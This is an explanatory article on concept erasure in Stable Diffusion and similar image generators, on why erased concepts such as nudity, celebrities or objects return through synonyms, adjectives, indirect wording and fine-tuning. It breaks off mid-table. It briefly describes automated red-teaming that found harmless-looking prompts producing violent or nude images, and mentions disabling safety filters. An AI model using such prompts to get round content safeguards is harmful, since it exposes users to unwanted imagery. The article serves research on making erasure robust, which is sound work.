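# How erased content returns by accident in image generators

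## What does it mean to erase a concept from an image generator?

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as a living person, a copyrighted character, a painter's style or nudity. The developer alters some of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and releases the altered copy, called an erased model. Ideally, the erased model draws everything else as well as the original did. Concept erasure is also called concept unlearning in many papers.

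Attackers can use specially built prompts to make a model produce erased content again, and a large literature covers their methods. Erased content can also return by accident, when people who aren't seeking it write ordinary prompts, edit their own pictures or train the model further on harmless images. How that can happen depends on what an erasure method changes inside the model and what it leaves unchanged. Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models with public weights, especially version 1.4, released in 2022.

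### How a diffusion model turns words into a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it produces an image by removing noise a little at a time. During training, an encoder first compresses a picture into a latent, a much smaller array of numbers on which all the later work takes place. The training program then adds random noise to the latent, a little or a lot depending on a step number $t$. The network has to predict that noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the picture's caption. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

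$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that the program added, $x_t$ the noisy latent, $c$ the caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$.

To generate a picture, the program starts from random noise determined by a single number, the seed. The network predicts the noise, a sampler subtracts part of the prediction, and the cycle repeats, often for 50 steps, until a clean latent remains. A decoder then turns the latent into pixels. Early steps settle the broad layout, and later steps settle the detail. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. A portrait of either man begins as a vague face that could be anyone's, and his identity becomes clear only after a turning point in the sequence.

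A text encoder, which is a language model, turns each token in the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. The denoising network, a U-Net in Stable Diffusion, uses these vectors in its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, that turn a text vector $c_i$ into a key $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v c_i$. The layer also computes a query $q$ for every position in the half-finished image. It compares queries with keys to get a map of how strongly each word affects each region, then adds the values to the image features, weighted by this map. The key for "car" determines where the word affects the image, and the value is what it adds there.

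Two things complicate erasure. First, the text encoder mixes its tokens, so every word's vector also carries traces of its neighbours. Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy. Second, much of a car's appearance comes from outside cross-attention. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar car images, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The self-attention layers, in which image regions exchange information, contributed to the car's features in both images.

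The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the pull of the prompt. The same network can also predict noise for an empty prompt, written ∅. At each step the sampler computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)]$$

The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture. The scale $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and 7.5 is a common setting.

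### Why developers erase instead of retraining

Image generators pick up unwanted content because their training data come from the open web, with little filtering. Cleaning the data and retraining can remove some of it, but not all. Stability AI did this for explicit images with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the I2P benchmark, a collection of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Retraining is also too slow to repeat every time a developer has to remove one artist.

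Filters require far fewer resources and leave the generator itself unchanged. A service can refuse certain prompts, check finished images with a classifier, or steer the sampler away from unwanted content while it runs, as Safe Latent Diffusion does. These methods work well enough when users can reach the model only through a company's interface, but anyone with the code and weights can switch them off. Instructions for disabling Stable Diffusion's own safety filter appeared online in 2022.

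Erasure edits the model's weights, as retraining does, but takes only minutes or hours and needs no new dataset. Gandikota and colleagues presented the change as permanent and argued that a developer could safely publish the weights because the concept was gone from them. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) define the ideal as a model trained from scratch on everything except the unwanted data, and treat erasure as an approximation that takes less computation. How good the approximation is depends on the method, and methods differ considerably in what they change.

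### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method by Gandikota and colleagues, needs only a short phrase naming the concept, and no pictures. It reverses the guidance formula and trains the model's weights to reproduce the result.

1. Make two copies of the model. One, with weights $\theta^*$, stays frozen. The other, with weights $\theta$, will change.
2. Let the changing copy begin an image for the phrase $c$, say "Van Gogh", and stop part-way, at a noisy latent $x_t$.
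3. Run the frozen copy on $x_t$ twice, once with the phrase and once with the empty prompt.
4. Combine the two predictions into a target: $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing, t)]$.
5. Adjust $\theta$ so that the changing copy's own prediction for $c$ moves towards the target. Repeat 1,000 times.

The target is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$, so the phrase now pushes the picture away from what it names. The rule follows from a statement about probabilities. The aim is a new distribution of images in which each image $x$ loses probability the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

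$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Bayes' rule expresses $P(c \mid x)$ in terms of $P(x \mid c)$ and $P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm then gives the expression in step 4, because a diffusion model's noise prediction is used in place of that gradient.

At the usual setting of $\eta = 1$, ESD's target is as far from the blank prompt's prediction as the concept's prediction is, but in the opposite direction. Short accounts of ESD tend to blur this point. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes ESD as mapping the concept to a blank prompt, which would be right for $\eta = 0$. The objective doesn't specify what the model should draw at the $\eta = 1$ target, and the results can be odd. When Lu and colleagues used ESD to erase celebrities in bulk, a smaller share of the pictures for those names contained a face.

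ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, so it removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him and has little effect on other painters' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers and removes visual features regardless of the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that produce nude images never mention it. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, far fewer than the retrained version 2.0 produced.

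ESD-u erases broadly, but it also damages other concepts. Across ten object classes, an image classifier's hit rate on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, while its hit rate on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Raising $\eta$ strengthens both effects. With $\eta = 1$, the method removed 83% of nudity and reduced accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%; with $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) also reports that ESD-u can seriously degrade concepts it should preserve, and mainly uses ESD-x in its comparisons. Some erasures were clearly partial even in the original tests. The hit rate for "church" fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model removed the crosses but still drew the building.

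### Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) treats each cross-attention matrix as a lookup table from text vectors to keys and values, and rewrites some of its entries. The developer lists the concepts to edit, $E$, and the concepts to preserve, $P$, and chooses a replacement for each concept in $E$. For example, "art" replaces the painter Kelly McKernan, and the empty prompt replaces nudity. A harmless concept that replaces an erased one is called an anchor concept, and it is usually broader. Concept ablation, a method from Kumari and colleagues the same year, trains "grumpy cat" towards the anchor "cat".

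The old matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ gives the value that the anchor's vector $c_*$ used to produce, $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_*$. UCE then looks for the new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum asks that the erased name should now produce what the anchor produced. The second asks that every preserved concept should produce what it always did. Both are squared errors of a linear map, so setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives an exact answer. It is shortest in matrix form. Let the columns of $X$ be the text vectors of the concepts in $E$, the columns of $V$ their target values $v_i^*$, and the columns of $Y$ the text vectors of the concepts in $P$. Then

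$$W = \big(V X^{\top} + W^{\text{old}}\, Y Y^{\top}\big)\big(X X^{\top} + Y Y^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

The same formula, with keys in place of values, gives the new $W_k$. The right-hand factor is invertible only if the vectors in the two lists together span the whole text space. Short lists can't span it, so the method adds one preservation term for each coordinate axis. The edit takes less than a minute.

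In tests on the same ten object classes, UCE reduced the average hit rate for the erased class to 2.6% and left the rate for the other classes almost unchanged (79.8%, against 78.2% before). General image quality stayed close to the original after UCE erased 100 artists, but fell sharply after it erased 500. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, rose from 14.5 to 72.4.

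UCE changes only the weights that turn words into keys and values. The layers that build shapes and textures keep their old weights, as do the image queries. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Receler* that a model with "car" erased may still draw a jeep, because the edit doesn't link the word "jeep" to the word "car".

### Other methods and newer models

Three more methods recur in experiments on accidental return.

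MACE (mass concept erasure) first applies a closed-form edit to the words around the target phrase so that they no longer carry traces of it. It then trains a small add-on for each concept to lower the phrase's attention weights, and merges the add-ons with a second closed-form step. After Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once, a detector recognised 4.3% of the erased faces and 84.6% of the faces they wanted to keep.

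*SalUn* (2023) uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept. It then fine-tunes those weights, according to the summary by Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024).

EraseDiff, from *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2024), uses two nested optimisation problems. The inner one removes the concept, and the outer one preserves the model's performance on everything else.

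All of these date from 2023 and 2024 and remain the standard points of comparison. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) still uses ESD and UCE as baselines. Some newer work refines the closed-form edit. *Empty SPACE* (2026) looks for a sparse matrix, while *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) computes its edit from the outputs of the cross-attention layers during denoising rather than from the input text vectors. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a component. Huang and colleagues' eraser has 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net and is trained against prompts optimised to bring the concept back.

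George and colleagues object to using any anchor, because someone has to choose what replaces the erased concept, and a poor choice causes additional damage. TILDE instead lowers the probability of each image according to how much of the concept it shows, without changing the relative odds of all other images.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer and use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel from noise to image. Older erasure methods do not always work on newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because that model uses a different noise schedule. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE suits any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, but MACE cannot work on autoregressive models, which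 produce an image piece by piece as a language model produces text.

New erasure methods have followed the new model designs. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in flow-matching models as a reward to maximise, and *EraseAnything++* (2026) covers both images and video. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several more for Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and video generators. A finding about ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore evidence about a mechanism, but it takes a separate test to show whether a current model behaves the same way.

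### Fine-tuning, LoRA and personalisation

People rarely use an open image model exactly as published. Fine-tuning continues the original training on a smaller set of images, with the same noise-prediction loss, until the model does well on, for example, botanical drawings. This can change any weight, including the ones that an erasure set.

Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It keeps the original matrix $W$ fixed and trains a correction to it,

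$$\hat W = W + BD,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $D$ short and wide. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and a rank of 4, that means 8,000 trainable numbers in place of a million. The correction fits in a small file that people can pass around and load into any compatible model. MACE's add-ons are LoRAs as well, so the same tool serves to erase a concept and to teach a new one.

Personalisation teaches a model one particular subject or style from a handful of pictures. DreamBooth does it by fine-tuning the model on those pictures under a rare token, written $v_*$, with prompts such as "a photo of a $v_*$". Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, write its loss as a sum of two noise-prediction errors,

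$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{inst}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$$

The first term of DreamBooth's training loss covers the user's own pictures. The second covers ordinary pictures of the wider class, such as dogs in general, and keeps the model from turning every dog into the user's dog. Textual inversion changes none of the generator's weights and only searches for a new text vector that makes the model draw the subject. This difference matters considerably for an erased model, because DreamBooth changes the weights that hold the erasure, while textual inversion leaves them alone and gives the model an input that the developer never considered.

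### How a classifier decides whether the concept is there

An erasure experiment produces thousands of images, far too many to judge by eye, so nearly every figure in this literature relies on another model to classify them. The experimenter generates a batch of images from fixed prompts, runs a detector on them and reports the share in which it finds the concept. For the object classes above, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images per class and counted how often ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, ranked the correct label first.

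The detector varies with the concept. For objects, Lu and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. For famous people, they used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which recognised more than 99% of the celebrity portraits they generated with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. For nudity, NudeNet detects exposed body parts. For violence, hate and self-harm, Suriyakumar and colleagues used Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images. To check for Iron Man, they asked Molmo, an open model that answers questions about images, whether the character was in each picture and who was in it, and they counted a "yes" or a correct name as a hit.

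A low score after erasure can exaggerate the effect if the unedited model also scored low. ResNet-50 recognised only 15.6% of the cassette players that the unedited model drew, and 0.6% after erasure. Detectors also make mistakes, and Gandikota and colleagues found that NudeNet reports male genitalia too often. For artistic style, they asked 13 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five genuine works. Genuine pictures averaged only 3.85, which shows that people are uncertain about style even when the work is real. The unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21, and pictures made after ESD-x had erased the artist averaged 1.12.

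Ruining a model is an easy way to make it rarely generate the erased concept, so Lu and colleagues score three things: whether the concept is gone when the prompt names it, whether it is gone when the prompt uses a synonym, and whether the model can still generate everything else. They combine the three scores into a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

### What an erasure forbids

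Every score of this kind is a statement about the prompts in the test. Liu and Zhang turn that observation into a formal one. Let $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces image $x$ for prompt $c$, let $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ be the set of images that show the unwanted concept, and let $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$ be the set of prompts that the erasure method works on. An erasure then aims at the condition

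$$p_\theta(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$$

The condition applies only to prompts in $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$ and to one setting of the weights. Liu and Zhang state in a proposition that the method has not genuinely removed the concept if some small change $\delta$ to the weights and some altered prompt $c'$ together give $p_{\theta+\delta}(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} \mid c') > 0$.

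In practice, the set of target prompts is small. ESD trains on a single phrase, such as an artist's name or the word "nudity". UCE redirects the vectors of the names on its list, and if a name has several tokens, it aligns only the last one. ESD-u also affects prompts that don't contain its phrase, because it edits layers that do not depend on the text. But the developer still has no guarantee that the concept is erased for prompts the training did not cover.

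The proposition is closer to a definition than to a theorem, and it doesn't specify what counts as "small". That limit matters because any generator, even one that never saw the concept, will learn to draw it with enough pictures and training. An experiment also can't confirm that a probability is exactly zero. If a detector finds nothing in 500 images, the concept could still appear in one of every 5,000. The proposition usefully distinguishes suppressing a concept, which means blocking it for certain inputs, from removing it, which means taking away the model's ability to produce it. The condition above requires only suppression, and experiments are needed to tell whether a given method achieves more.

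Reactivation is the return of an erased concept in a model's output. Under the formula, this can happen through a prompt outside the target set or a change in the weights. Neither requires bad intent. A benign user is someone who uses or adapts a model without seeking the erased content, such as an illustrator who describes a scene in her own words or a small firm that fine-tunes a published model on its product photographs. Suriyakumar and colleagues use the term concept resurgence for cases like the firm's, where an erased concept returns after later fine-tuning on unrelated data. The illustrator changes no weights, so whether the concept returns for her depends on how far the erasure reaches beyond the phrases it was built on.

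## Can ordinary prompts bring an erased concept back?

Ordinary prompts can bring an erased concept back, and on Stable Diffusion 1.4 they often do. An erasure that works well on the concept's name can fail when a prompt uses a synonym, a narrower word, or the same name with an adjective in front of it, or describes the concept without naming it. Developers can widen an erasure to cover more of these cases, but this tends to remove more of what they meant to keep.

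### A two-dimensional example

UCE's closed-form edit is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose that text vectors had only two coordinates and that $W^{\text{old}}$ were the identity matrix, so that each word's value was simply its own vector. A developer erases the word at $(1,0)$, with zero as its new value, and preserves the word at $(0,1)$. These two vectors already span the plane, so the method needs no extra preservation terms, and the formula gives

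$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends $(1,0)$ to zero and leaves $(0,1)$ where it was, so the edit meets both requirements exactly. Now take a related word at $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is on neither list:

$$W \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The related word's value loses its first component and keeps its second, so it is 80% of its original length. If the erased word were "car" and the related word "jeep", much of what "jeep" adds to a picture would survive.

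A perfect solution for the listed words therefore doesn't guarantee that related words are erased. But the example doesn't show that a jeep would appear, because the surviving component might carry only what "jeep" has in common with the preserved word. The example also leaves out most of the real model. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 coordinates, UCE edits keys as well as values, and the layers that follow are nonlinear.

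### Synonyms and narrower words

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used five methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One, AdvUnlearn, trains the model to resist prompts designed to bring the concept back. After erasing "cat", for example, the researchers prompted for a cat, for closely related terms such as "kitten" and "tabby", and for similar animals such as a tiger, which the model should still draw. They wrote more than ten prompts per concept and generated ten images from each. They did the same with artists. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP classified as showing the prompted concept.

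| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 |

With every method, the object came back more often under a synonym than under its own name. The relative gap was widest for AdvUnlearn, at 39.1% for synonyms against 8.7% for the name. UCE did much worse on the name itself than in its developers' own test (2.6%), but the two tests used different objects, prompts and classifiers. The synonym column also includes narrower terms, such as "tabby" for "cat", so some of these failures come from naming a type of the object rather than rewording its name.

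In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested hierarchy directly. They sorted 79 everyday objects from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, into 11 superclasses such as "vehicle", "animal" and "food". Each object has 64 prompts, made up of the bare name and the name with one or more of a size, a colour and a material, with three options for each. Each model produced four images for each of the 5,056 prompts, or 20,224 images in total, which CLIP and three question-answering models checked. The main results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six erasure methods: UCE, ESD, MACE, AdvUnlearn, SPM (which adds a small adapter) and RECE (which searches for text vectors that still produce the concept and suppresses them).

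Saha and colleagues found that erasing a superclass barely affected its members. After they erased "vehicle", CLIP still classed 91.6% to 95.4% of the images generated from prompts for cars, buses, bicycles and their variants as vehicles, depending on the erasure method. The figure for the unedited model was 95.7%. In one of the paper's examples, all six methods suppressed the word "food", but the edited models still drew a pizza when prompted with "a large pizza".

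Saha and colleagues report that subclasses survived in more than 80% of cases across six categories, although their results section gives the number as eight of the eleven. By the paper's CLIP scores, all six methods exceed 80% in seven categories. The lowest survival rates, between 57% and 66%, were for kitchen items and indoor objects. Some of the category labels are poor tests. CLIP could reasonably class almost any street scene as "outdoor", whatever the model had drawn in it, so the results for vehicles, animals and food are stronger evidence.

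A developer could avoid some of this by listing every kind of vehicle in advance. That is harder for a category such as violence, which has no agreed list of members.

Broad words may also be harder to erase because of how the model represents them. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the cross-attention layers of an erased model into the original model one at a time and measured how much each layer weakened the concept. The effect was concentrated in fewer layers for "corgi" than for "dog", and erasing "dog" depended more on which anchor the developer had chosen. Across 100 objects, 100 celebrities and 100 artists' styles, concepts whose effect was spread across more layers tended to leave more behind after erasure. The experiment didn't test whether this spread causes the failure.

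### Adjectives and companions

Adding an adjective can also bring the object back. Saha and colleagues found that, with all the methods, a model could still draw "a red bird" after "bird" was erased and "a large red metallic refrigerator" after "refrigerator" was erased. In general, objects came back more often when the prompt gave them more attributes.

Across all 64 prompts for an erased object, CLIP found the object in 92.7% of the unedited model's images. After erasure, the figure was 23.1% for RECE, 30.0% for UCE, 32.8% for ESD and 34.4% for SPM. The rates varied widely between objects. With RECE, beds still appeared in 13% of images and teddy bears in 73%.

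The text encoder is a likely cause. UCE edits the vector that "bird" has in the phrase the developer supplied. In "red bird", the encoder mixes some of "red" into that vector. If the erased vector were $(1, 0)$, the altered one would be roughly $(0.6, 0.8)$.

Saha and colleagues also looked at the models' attention maps. When an unedited model draws a couch, the map for "couch" is concentrated on the couch. When a couch appeared despite erasure, the map was scattered over the background. This is consistent with the couch coming from other words or layers rather than from the word "couch", although the maps alone can't establish that.

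A second object in the prompt can reveal a different fault, attribute leakage, in which the erased object's attribute moves to the other object. Saha and colleagues tested for it with prompts such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", where the bench is erased and the bird is not. If the attribute leaks, the model draws a wooden bird. Image generators also make this mistake without any erasure. Using CLIP to detect leakage, Saha and colleagues found it in 35.0% of the unedited model's images and in 52.1% (UCE) to 61.1% (SPM) of images after erasure. The often-quoted range of 17.13% to 26.08% is the increase in percentage points over the unedited model, not the share of images affected.

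Attribute leakage differs from reactivation because a picture can wrongly show a wooden bird without containing the erased bench. Reactivation was measured separately on the same prompts, and the erased object appeared with its attribute in between 24.4% and 33.0% of images, down from 92.2%. Both faults can occur in one picture. In another example, every method still drew the erased couch and also made the donut beside it large.

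### Prompts that never name the concept

An erased concept can return when a prompt mentions things usually associated with it. Zhang and colleagues erased "blood" and found that a prompt with words such as "red", "wound" and "stain" could still produce bloodstains. To see whether some concepts are more prone to this than others, they used a masked language model, which guesses a missing word from its context, to estimate how likely a concept's name was in a related sentence and in a neutral one. The ratio of the two probabilities was higher for concepts that came back more often. This ratio may help predict which erasures will fail, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the image generator, because it comes from a separate model and reflects how people write about a concept.

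In *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much harder it is to erase something that has no fixed name. Their benchmark covers two broad categories, harm and nudity, and four specific ones: celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles. Many prompts in older collections seldom produce unwanted content even from an unedited model, so a low score on them is weak evidence that erasure worked. For the main tests, Ren and colleagues kept only the harm and nudity prompts that had produced such content in at least four of five attempts, leaving 991 for harm and 1,539 for nudity. They tested ten erasure and steering methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

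UCE and ESD suppressed celebrities much more effectively than harmful content. UCE reduced the detection rate for celebrities from 94.1% to 0.2%, but reduced the rate of harmful images only from 76.8% to 53.6%. With ESD, the rates were 2.2% for celebrities and 50.7% for harmful images. Nudity rates were 10.5% with UCE and 12.0% with ESD. SEGA, which steers the model during generation, had the lowest rate of harmful images, at 16.9%, but its detection rate for celebrities was still 87.3%. For MACE, the paper's text gives a harmful image rate of around 55%, while its detailed results give 27.1%.

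Ren and colleagues suggest that harmful content is hard to erase because people describe it indirectly and in many ways, while a method like ESD works from a few words. A celebrity has one name, which nearly every prompt for that person contains. In a small test on Stable Diffusion 3, the methods also erased specific concepts better overall, but several hardly reduced harmful content. ESD lowered it only from 63.7% to 62.8%, possibly because the method is a poor fit for that model.

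The broad prompts in *Six-CD* come from four collections of material that tends to produce unsafe images, including one built for attacks. The benchmark therefore shows that erasures have trouble with varied and indirect wording, but it doesn't measure how often a benign user would run into the problem.

*ART* (2024) tested prompts closer to those a benign user might write, but its models had not been through erasure. It searches automatically for harmless-looking prompts that lead to harmful images. A language model writes a prompt, the generator produces an image, and a second model uses that image to propose changes that would bring it closer to a category such as violence or self-harm. After 50 rounds, text classifiers discard any prompt that is itself unsafe. One of the remaining prompts described a young woman with an angry face, a knife and fork in her hands and ketchup stains on her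 skin. Others produced a nude figure by mentioning "Eve".

*ART* reported success rates of 56.25% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.87% on version 2.1 and 63.31% on Stable Diffusion XL. All three ran without concept erasure or a safety checker, although Stability AI had filtered the training data of version 2.1. *ART* also produced unsafe images from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, which have filters, but it presented these only as case studies and gave no success rate.

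These figures can't be read as rates of accidental harm, because the search steered towards harmful pictures and counted a success if any of six image detectors flagged any of five images. Under the same rule, ordinary COCO captions gave 6.27% on version 1.5, which *ART* attributes mainly to oversensitive detectors. For concept erasure, *ART* matters mainly as early evidence that the natural illustration of a harmless text can be a harmful picture. An erasure built on the words "blood" or "nudity" doesn't directly target prompts about ketchup or Eve.

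Harmless concepts can also combine into an unwanted one. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "child" and "beer", which are acceptable separately but not in an image of a child drinking beer. Erasing either concept would block legitimate requests for it, so the erasure has to act on the relation between the two.

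CoGFD, an earlier method, tries to do that by having a language model list related combinations in a logic graph. Training then removes those combinations while keeping the individual concepts. According to Mansi and colleagues, CoGFD prevents accidental unsafe images only in the narrow range of scenarios the graph covers. If the developer never thought of a combination, no one erased it, so its appearance isn't a reactivation, although the user would see the same picture either way.

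### Why a wider erasure damages its neighbours

The obvious response to a surviving synonym is to erase the synonym as well. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the developer adds "jeep", at $(0.6, 0.8)$, to the list of words to send to zero. The plane now has to satisfy three requirements, and no matrix meets all of them. The formula returns the best compromise:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -0.24 & 0.68 \end{pmatrix}$$

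| Word | Original value | After erasing "car" | After erasing "car" and "jeep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "car" | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.24) |
| "jeep" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.4) |
| Preserved word | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.68) |

The second edit halves what was left of "jeep", but it also reduces the preserved word's value by about a third, and "car" is no longer exactly zero. This happens because "jeep" shares a component with the preserved word, and the matrix can't shrink that component for only one of them. A space of 768 coordinates has far more room, so a short list of words need not cause this conflict. The room runs out as the list grows or when the words lie close together.

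Ren and colleagues saw this with celebrities. After they erased one person, most methods still drew 44 other celebrities well. After ten erasures, the scores of ESD and UCE on those 44 had fallen significantly. After fifty, only three methods still preserved them well, and two of those had almost stopped erasing anyone.

Erasing even one concept can damage neighbouring ones. Saha and colleagues used four methods to erase "cup", and CLIP's hit rate for cups fell to between 8% and 10%. The hit rate for wine glasses also fell, from 91.2% to between 41.5% and 47.4%. In general, the concepts with text vectors closest to that of the erased concept were damaged most.

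The size of the damage is less certain than its pattern. Saha and colleagues found that average accuracy on the concepts a model should have kept fell from 92.2% to 66.9% with UCE, and to between 53% and 58% with the other methods. Amara and colleagues found that UCE reduced accuracy on similar objects, the concepts most at risk, only from 85.0% to 82.7%. UCE's developers saw no loss on their ten object classes. The tests use different prompts and count different concepts as preserved, but none of the three papers explains the gap. They agree that UCE damages related concepts less than most methods do. In Amara and colleagues' test, it also left the most synonyms of erased objects intact.

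Blocking more synonyms doesn't always reduce accuracy on similar concepts by the same amount. In the same test, synonyms brought back the erased concept far less often with Receler than with ESD (20.0% against 50.5%), while accuracy on similar objects was almost the same. Receler did much worse with artists. Accuracy on similar painters fell from 69.0% to 22.8%, perhaps because painters of one school share so much of their style.

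Erasure can also damage the rest of the image when a prompt contains the erased concept. Ren and colleagues gave a model with Iron Man erased a prompt in which he watches fireworks by a lake, and the fireworks disappeared with him. They also scored how well images matched the harmless part of such prompts. For every method and category, the match was worse than for entirely harmless prompts. People who include an erased concept without knowing it is off limits can therefore lose the rest of their picture too.

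The anchor also affects how far an erasure spreads. Zhang and colleagues kept the erasure method and its settings fixed and redirected ten concepts to five types of anchor. Anchors that overlapped with the erased concept did little damage to other concepts but suppressed the erased one least. Unrelated anchors suppressed it more strongly but did the most damage, to close neighbours and a wider pool of concepts. The best balance came from what they call sibling exclusive concepts, which belong to the same category as the erased concept but lack its defining features. For "corgi", the anchor might be another breed of dog.

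*SELECT* automates that choice. A language model proposes siblings, and the method discards those with strong links to the erased concept's usual context. It then picks whichever of the rest reads most naturally in the original prompts. The remaining siblings go on the list of concepts to preserve.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine concepts with SPEED, a closed-form erasure method. With a general anchor such as "sky" or "ground", CLIP still detected the erased concept in 35.6% of images and its synonyms in 44.1%. With *SELECT*, the figures were 0.5% and 7.6%. Accuracy on neighbouring concepts rose from 91.6% to 92.5%.

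This suggests that a good anchor can avoid much of the trade-off, but the comparison favours the method. The general anchor was a weak baseline that left a recognisable cat in 92% of the images after the attempt to erase "cat". A language model also generated both the siblings to protect and the neighbours in the test, so the two lists may overlap. The gain was smaller with a stronger eraser. When Zhang and colleagues combined *SELECT* with MACE to erase celebrities, recognition of the erased faces fell from 2.5% to 1.6%, but the model drew the remaining celebrities slightly less well, and the combined score for erasure and preservation fell from 87.3 to 86.3.

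## Can a new seed, a user's own picture or a faster sampler bring an erased concept back?

Developers usually train an erasure on text prompts and test it with a fixed seed, sampler and number of steps. Users change all of these, and many start from a picture or a downloaded embedding. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, pictures and embeddings can bring erased objects back very often. A new seed hardly changes the average failure rate, but it can bring the concept back under a prompt that had seemed safe. Older erasure methods also do badly on few-step models, but mostly because they fail to remove the concept in the first place.

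### A new seed

The same prompt gives a different picture with each seed. The probability $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ in Liu and Zhang's condition is taken over all seeds, so if the concept appears on a second seed, the erasure never met the condition for that prompt. A test that generates only one image per prompt can miss this failure.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, measured the problem with 200 prompts from the nudity part of *Six-CD*. Each version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated one image per prompt with the benchmark's own seed, then 20 more with random seeds, or 4,000 further images per version. They checked the images with Open-NSFW2, a nudity classifier. The last column of the table gives the percentage of random-seed images that showed nudity, counting only prompts whose benchmark-seed image showed none.

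| Method | Benchmark seed | 20 random seeds | Other seeds, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
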